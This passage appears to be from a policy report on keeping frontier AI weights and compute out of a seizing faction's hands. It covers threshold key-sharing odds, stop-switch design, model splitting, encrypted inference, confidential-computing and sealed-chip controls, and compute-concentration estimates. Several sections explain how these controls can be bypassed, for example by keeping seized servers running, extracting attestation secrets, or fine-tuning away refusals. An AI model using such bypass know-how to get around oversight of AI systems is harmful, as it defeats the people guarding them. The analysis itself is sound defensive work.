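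Lawful users also need six approvals. If each of the nine holders is unavailable 20 percent of the time because of illness, a lost share or a broken connection, at least four will be unavailable about 8.6 percent of the time, and nobody will be able to decrypt the weights. That is still better than relying on one person, who would be unavailable 20 percent of the time.

The table shows how both risks change with the number of approvals. Its last column adds a 5 percent chance of a single event that captures all nine holders at once.

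| Approvals needed, out of nine | Faction gets enough | Lawful use fails | Faction gets enough, counting the shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% | Under 0.001% | 87.2% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 0.03% | 29.9% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26.2% | 5.0% |
| 9 | Under 0.001% | 86.6% | 5.0% |

Shamir suggested setting n, the number of keyholders, at 2k − 1, where k is the number who must approve. With nine holders, that means five approvals, which balances the risk of a failed decryption against the risk of a faction seizing the key. For AI weights, there is a good case for requiring six, because a failed decryption usually causes a delay of a day or two, while a faction that gets the weights may never give them back.

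The shared event affects the risk of capture far more than whether the rule requires five, six or seven keyholders. Under the six-of-nine rule, it raises that risk from 0.3 to 5.3 percent. Adding holders barely helps. A 12-of-18 rule would cut the independent part of the risk to about 0.002 percent, but the total would still be 5.0 percent. Keeping nine holders and halving the chance of the shared event would cut the total to 2.8 percent.

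Such events include a president having all nine holders arrested, or a flaw in software they all use. NIST warns that when every machine has the same vulnerability, breaking into all of them may be as easy as breaking into one, and it lists operating systems, hardware designs, locations and passwords among the things that should differ. By the same reasoning, human keyholders should also differ in which government can arrest them, which employer can dismiss them and who appointed them. Nine officials whom one leader can dismiss provide protection closer to that of one keyholder than that of nine.

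Pressure on some holders can also make the others easier to coerce without ensuring that they all give in. If news of the first arrests raised the chance of coercing each holder from 20 to 50 percent, the faction would coerce six or more holders about 25 percent of the time, even if each still decided independently.

The risk of theft also grows over time. Suppose thieves have a 20 percent chance each year of copying any given share. If the shares never change, the thieves have about a 23 percent chance of holding at least six after three years. If the holders replace their shares at the end of every year, the three-year risk falls to about 0.9 percent. Replacing shares does not help against a keyholder whom a faction still controls, because that person also receives a new share unless the others exclude them.

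### Approval to start and power to stop

A keyholder who refuses to approve the next decryption does not stop a model that is already running. Stopping it requires a separate mechanism with its own threshold, because the one used for starting is poorly suited to the task.

Suppose that any one of nine holders can use a stop switch, and that each independently has a 2 percent chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent. Requiring two holders cuts this to 1.3 percent, and requiring three cuts it to 0.06 percent.

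*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when each of several people can take an action alone, it happens more often than it should, even if they all mean well. If any of the nine holders can use a switch, the most alarmed one decides whether it is used. A single holder would also decide if starting needed all nine approvals, because the most cautious one could block it.

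Requiring more holders to agree to a stop makes it more likely to fail in a real emergency, when some holders will be under arrest, out of reach or unsure what is happening. If each has a 50 percent chance of acting, a switch that needs one holder fails 0.2 percent of the time, one that needs two fails 2 percent, and one that needs three fails 9 percent. If stopping took six holders, as starting does, it would fail about 75 percent of the time.

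This is why designers usually require many approvals to start a system and few to stop it. In Vault, for example, opening a server takes a threshold of shares, but a single operator with full administrator rights can lock it again so that a company can react quickly to an intrusion, according to HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal*. The asymmetry makes sense where a wrongful start does lasting harm and a wrongful stop only causes delay. It makes less sense once hospitals or a country's cyber defences depend on the model, because a faction could then shut the model down to disable its opponents during an attack.

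If any one holder can stop the system but restarting it takes six of nine approvals, four holders can keep it off indefinitely by refusing to approve. One remedy would be to let a single holder impose a short pause and require two or three holders to extend it.

Expiring permissions let keyholders stop a system by declining to renew its licence to run. If six of nine must sign each renewal, any four can shut the system down by doing nothing. But accidental absences can also cause shutdowns. If renewals are weekly and each keyholder is absent 20 percent of the time, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is about 99 percent. If each is absent only 3 percent of the time, the chance is about 0.5 percent. Such a scheme therefore needs very reliable keyholders, or permissions that last long enough for several attempts at renewal.

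### What split keys leave unprotected

All these probabilities apply only to opening a locked file. If a faction copies the decrypted weights from a running machine, the risk depends on how well the hardware protects weights in use. Vault has the same gap. After enough people have entered their shares, the server keeps its main key in memory until someone locks the server, it restarts, or its storage fails.

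The protection a rule gives also depends on who controls the software that enforces it. If a key service holds the whole key and releases it under a policy, an administrator can change the required number of approvals from six to one. A properly split key has no such setting, but keyholders still rely on software to store their shares and show them what they are approving. If one company writes that software for all nine keyholders, a single malicious update could send the company every share, or display a routine safety test while the keyholders approve something else.

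Whoever chooses the keyholders can also defeat the rule. NIST asks who decides which parties take part, and points out that a single organisation may have set up all the machines even when no dealer ever knew the key. That organisation might then hold all nine shares under nine names.

Keyholders sometimes give up the threshold rule because it is inconvenient. Someone has to gather the shares each time a HashiCorp Vault server restarts, so HashiCorp offers an automatic mode in which an outside device or cloud service decrypts the main key. The company expects most users to prefer this mode. The usual threshold of keyholders must approve the switch once. After that, the server opens without them, and whoever controls the outside device or service can decide whether it opens.

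## Engineering tests: running a model that no single party holds

Split keys protect a weights file only until someone decrypts it to run the model. To protect the model while it runs, engineers have tried dividing it so that no machine has all of it in readable form, or sealing the whole model inside hardware that the operator cannot open. Dividing the model has so far been too insecure or too slow for frontier AI. Sealed hardware runs at nearly full speed, but it has to withstand tampering by a faction that occupies the building.

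### Splitting the layers

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the result to the next. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), by a team mostly from DeepMind, proposed giving different layers to different parties so that nobody could run or train the model alone. In its two-party example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the activations to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the corrections Alice needs to adjust her layer. Either of them can stop the model at any moment by refusing to do the next step, whereas keyholders can no longer stop it once the file is open.

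The protection depends on how hard it would be for Bob to replace Alice's layer. In what Martic and colleagues call the model completion problem, Bob has the training data and every weight except Alice's, and he must recover the model's original performance with as little training as possible. The researchers measure the difficulty as the ratio of the training needed to reach a given performance by the fastest retraining method to the training originally needed to reach it. A ratio of 1 means that Bob's stolen layers save him no training.

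To estimate the ratio, they trained a network, reset one part of it to random values and trained it again. They did this with two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three systems that learned to play video games. Both classifiers needed about 40 percent as much training as the original run to regain their full performance, and often regained lower levels of performance much faster. The amount of retraining depended on the missing layer's type and position, and hardly at all on its number of weights. The game-playing systems were harder to complete, because a damaged player can no longer produce the skilled play it had learned from. One of them became much easier to complete when the attacker had records of the trained player's games.

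The 40 percent figure is an upper limit. Martic and colleagues tried only four retraining methods and thought it likely that much faster ones exist. Even if retraining took 40 percent of the original compute, that would not stop a faction whose cluster could do a whole frontier training run in weeks. Modern language models may also be easier to complete than AlexNet, an older classifier. Like ResNet50, they have connections that carry information past each layer, and ResNet50 regained half or 80 percent of its performance with much less retraining, relative to training from scratch, than AlexNet did. An attacker who had recorded the activations entering and leaving the missing layer could also train a replacement to imitate it. Martic and colleagues mention this risk but did not test it.

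Splitting a model by layers also fits badly with a k-of-n rule. If nine parties each held a ninth of the layers, any one of them could stop the model, by accident or on purpose. To let any six run it, a designer would have to divide the model into 126 pieces and distribute them like the keys in Shamir's cabinet example, so that any five holders lacked exactly one piece. If the model had about 126 layers, those five would be missing a single layer, roughly as in the attack that Martic and colleagues simulated.

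Distance between holders also slows generation, because each token has to pass through every layer before the next one can start. If nine holders were 50 milliseconds apart, one conversation would advance by only about two tokens a second, although many conversations could run at the same time.

No comparable test on a large language model appears to have followed. Engineers have instead split models to keep secrets from a machine's operator. They put the sensitive parts in an enclave, a protected area of the main processor, and leave the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary AI chip. *SecureInfer* (2025) reports that a model split this way took about twice as long to run as it did on the AI chip alone, and produced 8.44 tokens a second. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports an average slowdown of 8.4 times for a scheme that hides only the user's prompt. Neither system divides authority, because both parts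 of the model run for the same operator.

### Computing on numbers that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation splits each weight among the parties instead of dividing the model by layer. Each party holds a random-looking share of every weight, and the parties run the model on these shares without reassembling the weights.

Suppose two servers hold shares of a weight x and an input y, so that x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, with all arithmetic modulo 17. To add x and y, each server adds its own two shares. Multiplication is harder because it requires two random numbers, a and b, and their product c = ab, all prepared in advance and held only as shares. The servers exchange their shares of d = x − a and e = y − b, so both learn d and e, which reveal nothing about x and y because a and b are random. Since x = a + d and y = b + e, the product is xy = c + db + ea + de, and each server can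 compute its share of that sum.

For example, let x = 3, y = 4, a = 5 and b = 2. The servers learn only that d is −2, or 15 modulo 17, and that e is 2. The formula gives 10 − 4 + 10 − 4 = 12, which equals xy, but neither server has learned x or y. The answer also exists only as shares, which the servers must combine to read it, so either server can block any output of the model by withholding its share.

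Running a model this way is slow because it takes so much work. A model with 7 billion weights does about 7 billion multiplications for each token. Software can process many at once, but it still has to prepare random numbers, exchange messages and use more elaborate procedures for functions other than sums and products. According to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA was the first system to run a model of this size in this way, with three parties, and it needed about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours. Later systems have improved on particular steps, but the survey reported in November 2026 that these methods were still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. It also found that most tests used models no larger than about the size of BERT, a language model from 2018 with a few hundred million weights at most.

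Reported speeds can also leave out part of the work. *FuseFSS* (2026) tests a two-server method with one recent Nvidia chip per party, and reports the preparation for each run separately from the time it takes to answer. Whoever does that preparation needs to be monitored. In the example above, someone who knew a and saw d could add them to get the weight. A company that prepared the random numbers for both servers and could read their messages could therefore rebuild the model without further permission.

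PUMA's test also assumed that the parties would follow the procedure, even if they tried to learn what they could from the data they saw. A faction trying to seize the model could not be counted on to do so. Some protocols protect against parties that cheat, but they require more computation, and none can help once enough parties pool their shares.

Homomorphic encryption instead lets a single computer calculate with encrypted numbers without ever having the key. Martic and colleagues explain how this could divide control. The keyholders would encrypt the weights, give them to an operator and keep shares of the key. The model's answers would also be encrypted, so the keyholders would have to decrypt each one. Soldiers who captured the data centre could not read the weights or the answers without the key.

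In the leading recent test, *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) encrypted the user's question but left the weights readable on the server. Their system took 43 seconds to produce the first token from Llama3-8B, a small model that normally starts to answer in well under a second. They estimate that the encrypted calculation would need 112 terabytes of memory, about 7,000 times the size of the model, without their compression method, which reduced this by a factor of more than 100. The encryption scheme can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so programmers must approximate every other function with polynomials. Each encrypted number can also be multiplied only a limited number of times in a row before it needs a slow refresh. Encrypting the weights as well would be slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a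 readable one.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Confidential computing lets one machine hold the whole model while keeping the machine's operator from reading it. Attestation makes this useful to keyholders by proving which program is running. When the machine starts, its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Each keyholder can check the signature, compare the fingerprint with that of a program they have approved, and only then send their part of the decryption key, encrypted so that only this machine can read it. If the approved program has no function for exporting weights, the operator can run the model but should be unable to copy it.

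Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how this protection affects performance. They used one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips and an Intel processor, and ran the same jobs from the same disks with the protection on and off.

| Job | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Inference on one chip, with adapted software | Under 1% |
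| Inference with a 229-billion-weight model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Inference on one chip, with standard software in its slow mode | 35–39% |

The arithmetic runs at full speed, but encrypting messages between chips and from the main processor to the chips slows the system down. Each instruction sent to a chip took about 12 microseconds longer, and the software sends 181 of them per token. In a simplified test, this delay made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software packed all the instructions into one batch, the slowdown fell to 4 percent.

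*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper from April, says protected hardware is ready to enforce rules on smaller models but not yet on frontier ones, because the protected area has to extend to the AI chips. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid's tests included a model with 397 billion weights spread over eight protected chips. Their results show that speed is no longer a serious obstacle for models that fit in one server. But a frontier training run uses thousands of chips in many servers, and they did not measure traffic between servers. They work at a company called Confidential.ai, and they assumed that the hardware was secure.

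The security of confidential computing is the weak point. Academic researchers have defeated it on server processors when they had physical access to the machine. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, noted that Nvidia did not claim its version could resist sophisticated physical tampering. They added that researchers sometimes find serious flaws that can be exploited without physical access.

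Confidential computing was mainly a way for customers to use a cloud company's machines without having to trust its administrators. A cloud company that took its own servers apart to spy on a customer would risk its whole business. A faction that has occupied a data centre doesn't face that risk, and it has the machines, the electricity, perhaps the technicians, and as much time as the rest of the country allows it. It also needs to succeed only once, because it can run weights extracted from a single server on any other chips it controls. If it instead extracts the secret that a server uses for attestation, it could imitate an approved machine, and honest keyholders might send it the key.

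Servers lose the contents of their working memory soon after the power goes off, so staff who cut the power before the intruders reach the racks would leave only encrypted files behind. The keyholders could then refuse to approve a restart. But if the faction keeps the machines running, it can go on using the model through the approved program without breaking the protection. To prevent this, the program would have to require fresh approval at intervals. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for guarding model weights, calls for AI chips that protect the weights even when someone physically attacks the hardware.

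### Sealed chips with their own rules

The most detailed plan for such a chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned three reports on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip inside a sealed case with a second, much simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which would check it against a set of rules and encrypt any outgoing data.

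This arrangement could restrict where a model runs. The guarantee processor would encrypt the weights before they left the case, so that only particular other sealed chips could decrypt them. To connect chips into a cluster, each guarantee processor would create a temporary key and send it only to chips on an approved list. In one version, it would first need an outside authority's permission. An administrator could then move the encrypted weights anywhere but run them only on chips that the authority had approved.

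Either a chip's owner alone or a quorum of states could set the chip's rules. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for the second case, in which the guarantee processor installs a proposed update only if it has valid signatures from at least k different authorised signers. The k-of-n rule then governs the running machine as well as the stored file.

An update could also change the list of signers. A faction that once obtained enough signatures, perhaps for an update that looked routine, could remove the other signers and approve all later updates alone. Petrie and Aarne allow for different thresholds for different kinds of update, and changes to the list of signers should have the highest threshold.

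The case would have to detect an intrusion and respond before the intruder reached the chip. One method is to embed a fine wire mesh in the walls and measure its electrical properties, which change if somebody drills through it. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power was off. If the device detected an intrusion, it would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip, for example with a voltage surge or by permanently altering thousands of tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues want this mechanism to be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

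Self-destructing chips are better suited to preventing seizure than to most other uses. A company whose chips destroy themselves by mistake loses a great deal of money, but a faction that breaks into a data centre and ends up with scrap has gained very little. The threat works only if the faction believes it and the chips' protective cases are good enough. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat even the best cases that exist today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. If that cost were high, it would protect a cluster of 100,000 chips fairly well, because an attacker would have to pay it for every chip. It would protect the weights less, because they could leak from a single chip.

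### Permissions that expire inside the chip

A faction can block a stop command by disconnecting the data centre. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. His design therefore relies on permissions that expire, so a chip stops if no renewal arrives.

Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a basic version that needs only new firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. A regulator signs a licence, a small file that names one chip, grants it a number of clock cycles and carries a serial number. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then adds the cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks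 for another licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler version that would let the chip continue at reduced capacity.

If a chip has only one check of this kind, an attacker with the right tools has only one target to disable. Petrie's newer design would put thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip, each controlling some essential operation such as addition or data routing. Each block generates a random number, and the authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. A block uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits beside them.

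The allowance in each block starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. If someone seized the building, cutting the power for a moment would therefore make every chip in it unusable until the keyholders signed again. In the firmware version, however, a chip could store several unused licences and keep working after a restart.

The length of the licence matters as much as the circuit. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. Petrie and colleagues give the example that flexHEG devices might have to install an update every three months. Three months may be fine for enforcing a treaty, but a faction that seized a data centre just after a renewal could use it throughout a coup and well into the new regime.

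A licence also limits only the amount of computation, not its purpose. Petrie and colleagues concede that when a chip is used to search for weaknesses in a computer system, it cannot detect whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. The keyholders would have to learn of a seizure some other way and then withhold the next signature. Whoever issues the licences could also defeat the scheme, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists forged licences among its main risks. To guard against the theft of a signing key, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

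### What exists so far

Confidential computing is already sold commercially. Many devices reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. IBM and Private Machines sell sealed processors for cryptographic work that meet the highest American standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, although researchers broke an older one from IBM. AI chips are harder to seal because each can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the case. Petrie and Aarne also mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors how much power a chip uses.

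The rest existed only as proposals in the spring of 2026. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they were to use. Built-in off-switches and flexHEG devices fell into the second-lowest class, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Requiring several parties to sign before a training run can start fell into the lowest class. Ansari found no prototype of this and no settled answer to basic questions such as what happens when one signatory does not respond.

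New chips also take years to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. They think an outside team with $10 million to $100 million could be faster by modifying the network card, which connects a server to the rest of its cluster. If that went smoothly, deployment could take two to four years. Until then, a faction could run a stolen model on chips without such controls.

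### Who controls the controls

All these devices move trust from the people who run a data centre to the people who make its chips. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that in confidential computing the chain of trust starts in the manufacturer's hardware instead of the cloud company's software. A president who could force one manufacturer to sign new firmware might be able to remove the protection from every chip of that type, and also to switch off everyone else's chips. Ansari regards the power to disable chips remotely as a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would refuse to accept.

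Requiring a quorum of signatures would prevent the manufacturer from changing the rules alone, but whether it helps against a seizure depends on how many signatures each action needs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that new rules should need approval from every member of a small group of major states. But if the old rules expired and one state refused to sign the next version, every chip would stop, and that state could demand concessions from the rest. They therefore suggest requiring fewer signatures, perhaps only one, to extend the current rules. For operating licences, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states might be enough, so that no state could have its chips turned off unless all of them agreed.

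That is a reasonable protection for a state that fears its rivals, but it wouldn't stop a faction that had captured one of those states, because the faction could keep renewing its own licences. Preventing this would mean requiring signatures from outside the country for each renewal, and every participating country would have to accept that foreigners could turn off its chips. The flexHEG reports mostly address competition between governments, so they tend to favour letting each government keep running its chips.

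A second defence is to publish the guarantee processor's design, so that outsiders could study it and compare it with finished chips. Projects such as OpenTitan already publish designs for security chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart about one device in a thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them. If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 0.1 percent. Sampling can therefore reveal a plan to free a whole cluster from its rules, but it would probably miss a single altered chip, which is enough to leak a model.

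Dividing the supply chain could cover part of that gap. Two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would work only when both processors gave the same output. They could also put one bloc's sealed case inside the other's. A hidden flaw in one part would then be of little use without a matching flaw in the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more radical approach that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. Inspectors would split the light in a cluster's optical cables and record a fingerprint of all its traffic. This proposal is still conceptual, and it would provide evidence of misuse without preventing it.

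If a chip works only when two processors from different manufacturers agree, either manufacturer can stop it, because one faulty or sabotaged processor is enough to cause a mismatch. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors, each from a different manufacturer, and following any two that agree. No single manufacturer could then free a chip from its rules or shut it down, but any two working together could do either.

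## Measurements: where the computing power is and how far it can be spread

Controls built into chips would have to cover millions of machines, and nobody has a complete list of where those machines are. The best public figures are estimates, most of them by the research group Epoch AI. According to these estimates, the world's AI chips are spread across many buildings but belong to a few companies and are mostly in one country. Adding more buildings would therefore do little to reduce this concentration.

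### Countries, owners and sites

Chips differ in speed, so researchers convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's rated speed, in 8-bit operations per second, by that of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It estimates sales from chip makers' accounts, company statements and analysts' reports, and the high end of most of its ranges is about twice the low end. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were running by then, because installation takes months.

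Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI computing power had ended up in the United States since 2022. China had about 10 percent, including chips it makes itself. An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, added up known clusters instead and gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 percent.

Smuggling makes China's share especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A control scheme that relied on exporters' paperwork would miss smuggled chips.

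Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world total. Five developers of frontier models together probably used less than half of the computing power running in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents that month (with a range of 1.3 to 2.2 million), Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million.

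OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's AI computing power could grow quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with a fifth of it, grow a third faster than the total each year, and use about 80 percent within five years.

Epoch AI studies individual sites using satellite images, building permits and company statements. It estimates how much power a building can handle from the visible cooling equipment, then estimates the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which covers a site in Texas that OpenAI uses, counts the first building as complete partly because many cars were neatly parked outside. Oracle, which owns the chips, announced in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI inferred from the pace of construction that the last two opened around the start of November, so a quarter of the site's total is still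 unconfirmed.

The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates for the three largest sites by computing power and for a Chinese site. The estimates for the Chinese site come from *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
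| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

The companies that use a computing site often don't own it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that SpaceXAI shares that site with two customers, Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Anthropic also rents all of Colossus 1, an older site nearby. Anthropic therefore runs models on chips that a competitor owns and could switch off.

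If the world's computing power has kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, the total is now around 50 million H100-equivalents, and the largest site, Colossus 2, has about 3 percent of it. The shares in the table below come from different dates, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What a faction captures | Share of the world's AI computing power |
|---|---|
| The largest site | About 3% |
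| Everything OpenAI uses | 10–15% |
| Everything Google owns | About 25% |
| Everything the five largest owners have | 71% |
| Everything in the United States | 72% |

To get more than half of the world's AI computing power, a faction would have to storm dozens of sites or control four companies. Google owns a quarter, and the three largest of the other four owners bring the total to at least 59 percent. The US government would also have more than half if it could command every site on its territory.

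### What one captured site would give a faction

A faction might not need most of the world's chips if one site could run enough copies of a frontier model. For example, Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The eight buildings would then hold about 400,000.

The number of chips needed to hold one copy of a model depends on the model's size. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A Blackwell chip of the type installed in the first building has 192 gigabytes of fast memory, so six chips can hold one copy, and 400,000 chips can hold about 67,000 copies.

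The sizes of closed frontier models are secret, but a model with a few trillion weights could take up several terabytes. The table shows how much a model's size matters.

| Size of the weights | Chips per copy | Copies in one building | Copies at the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 terabytes | 3 | 16,700 | 133,000 |
| 1 terabyte | 6 | 8,300 | 67,000 |
| 5 terabytes | 27 | 1,900 | 15,000 |

These are upper limits, because the chips also need memory for the text each copy is working on. But the workforce is larger than the number of copies, since one copy can handle many tasks at once. Abilene could support at most about 1.7 million AI workers at the rate of 240,000 chips per million workers, calculated earlier for the open model Kimi K2.6.

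A faction that seized even one building could run thousands of copies of the model. It would not have sole control of AI, because Abilene has only about 2 percent of the world's computing power and OpenAI has many other sites. If the company's leaders still controlled those sites, they could run the same model against the intruders. The captured site would be most valuable to a faction that had also stopped everyone else from using their own sites, or that needed an advantage for only a few days.

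The faction would need the decrypted weights as well, along with cooling and about 100 megawatts for each building's computing equipment.

### Why spreading out the training is not enough

Training a model takes far more arithmetic than using it to write one answer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the standard formula for training, six operations per weight for each token of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens under this formula. Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and training took about 47 billion times as many.

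A developer has to finish training within months, so it divides the work among thousands of chips. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train the Llama model with 405 billion weights. Running one copy of a finished model takes only enough chips to hold its weights. Stored at one byte each, Llama's weights fit in the memory of six H100s. Barnett estimates that a frontier model generally takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and a few to run.

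Suppose nine countries train a model together because none of them has enough chips to do it alone. A faction that seized one country's chips could not train the next frontier model on them, or would need much longer to do so. But once a model is finished, a faction in any of the nine countries can run thousands of copies in a single building if it obtains the decrypted file. Adapting a finished model also takes much less computing power than training one, so the faction could probably remove the model's refusals too. The countries therefore need split keys and protected hardware to guard the finished model, even if they spread the training over many sites.

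### How training works across distant sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that are often confused in policy discussions. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, mainly because several sites can draw on more electricity than one. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way, though neither company has published the distances between its sites. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute chips and no central body is in charge.

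Both rely on training methods that send little data between sites. Normally, groups of chips train copies of a model on different parts of the data and combine their corrections after every step. This requires fast links, typically 400 gigabits per second or more inside a modern data centre. Low-communication training combines the corrections much less often. The best-known family of these methods, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), dates from 2023.

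Every site starts with the same weights and its own portion of the training text. It trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 50. It then calculates how much each weight has changed, compresses these changes and sends them to the other sites. The sites average the changes, apply the average to the weights they all started from, and begin the next round with identical copies.

Suppose one weight starts at 10.0 at two sites, and after a round of local training it is 10.4 at one and 10.2 at the other. The changes, 0.4 and 0.2, average 0.3, so in the simplest version both sites start the next round at 10.3.

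Sites that exchange weight changes every 50 steps instead of every step make 50 times fewer exchanges. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods can often make synchronisation up to 500 times less intensive. INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion weights, was trained by contributors on different continents whose sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A newer version of DiLoCo sends one part of the weights at a time while the chips continue training, so the chips are idle for less time.

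The largest published training run based on DiLoCo produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights. According to Rahman, its developers compressed the weight changes 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. The model matched Llama-2-70B, Meta's 2023 model, after training on substantially less text. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. Independent chip owners have therefore shown that they can train a useful model together, but they haven't shown that they can train one near the frontier.

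### What long distances cost

Rahman built a simulation to estimate how well these methods would work at larger scales. Copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes roughly 2 to 10 percent of the computation. Heavy compression wastes about another 1 percent.

Averaging many copies usually wastes far more computation. Two copies may each reach good weights by different routes, while their average is worse than either. In Rahman's scenarios, this effect leaves 15 to 90 percent of the useful computation. The loss grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. The hardware for a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about three times as much over links of 100 megabits per second, about the speed of household broadband, as in a single cluster.

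The simulation is based on experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and up to 16 copies. Rahman extends the results to as many as 250 times more copies. The figures for the largest runs are therefore uncertain, but the extrapolations mostly use low estimates of efficiency.

A lawful project with a few large sites would face an easier problem, because it could lay fast cables between them and would need fewer copies. Rahman cites a 2025 analysis by Sevilla and Troynikov, who concluded that 23 large data centres, drawing 10 gigawatts in total, could train one model together over 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Distance is therefore not a serious technical obstacle to MacAskill's plan to put half of an international project's computing power outside the United States.

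Security is a stronger objection. In the basic form of low-communication training, every site holds a complete copy of the weights, so each new site is another place from which someone could steal the model.

Developers can also divide each copy among several sites, so that no site holds all of it. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, tested a version of this in which each worker trains only one block of a model. On a small text-prediction task, this method came close to the accuracy of ordinary training. But in their shared run, a coordinator collected the blocks and assembled them, so whoever controlled the coordinator would have had the full model.

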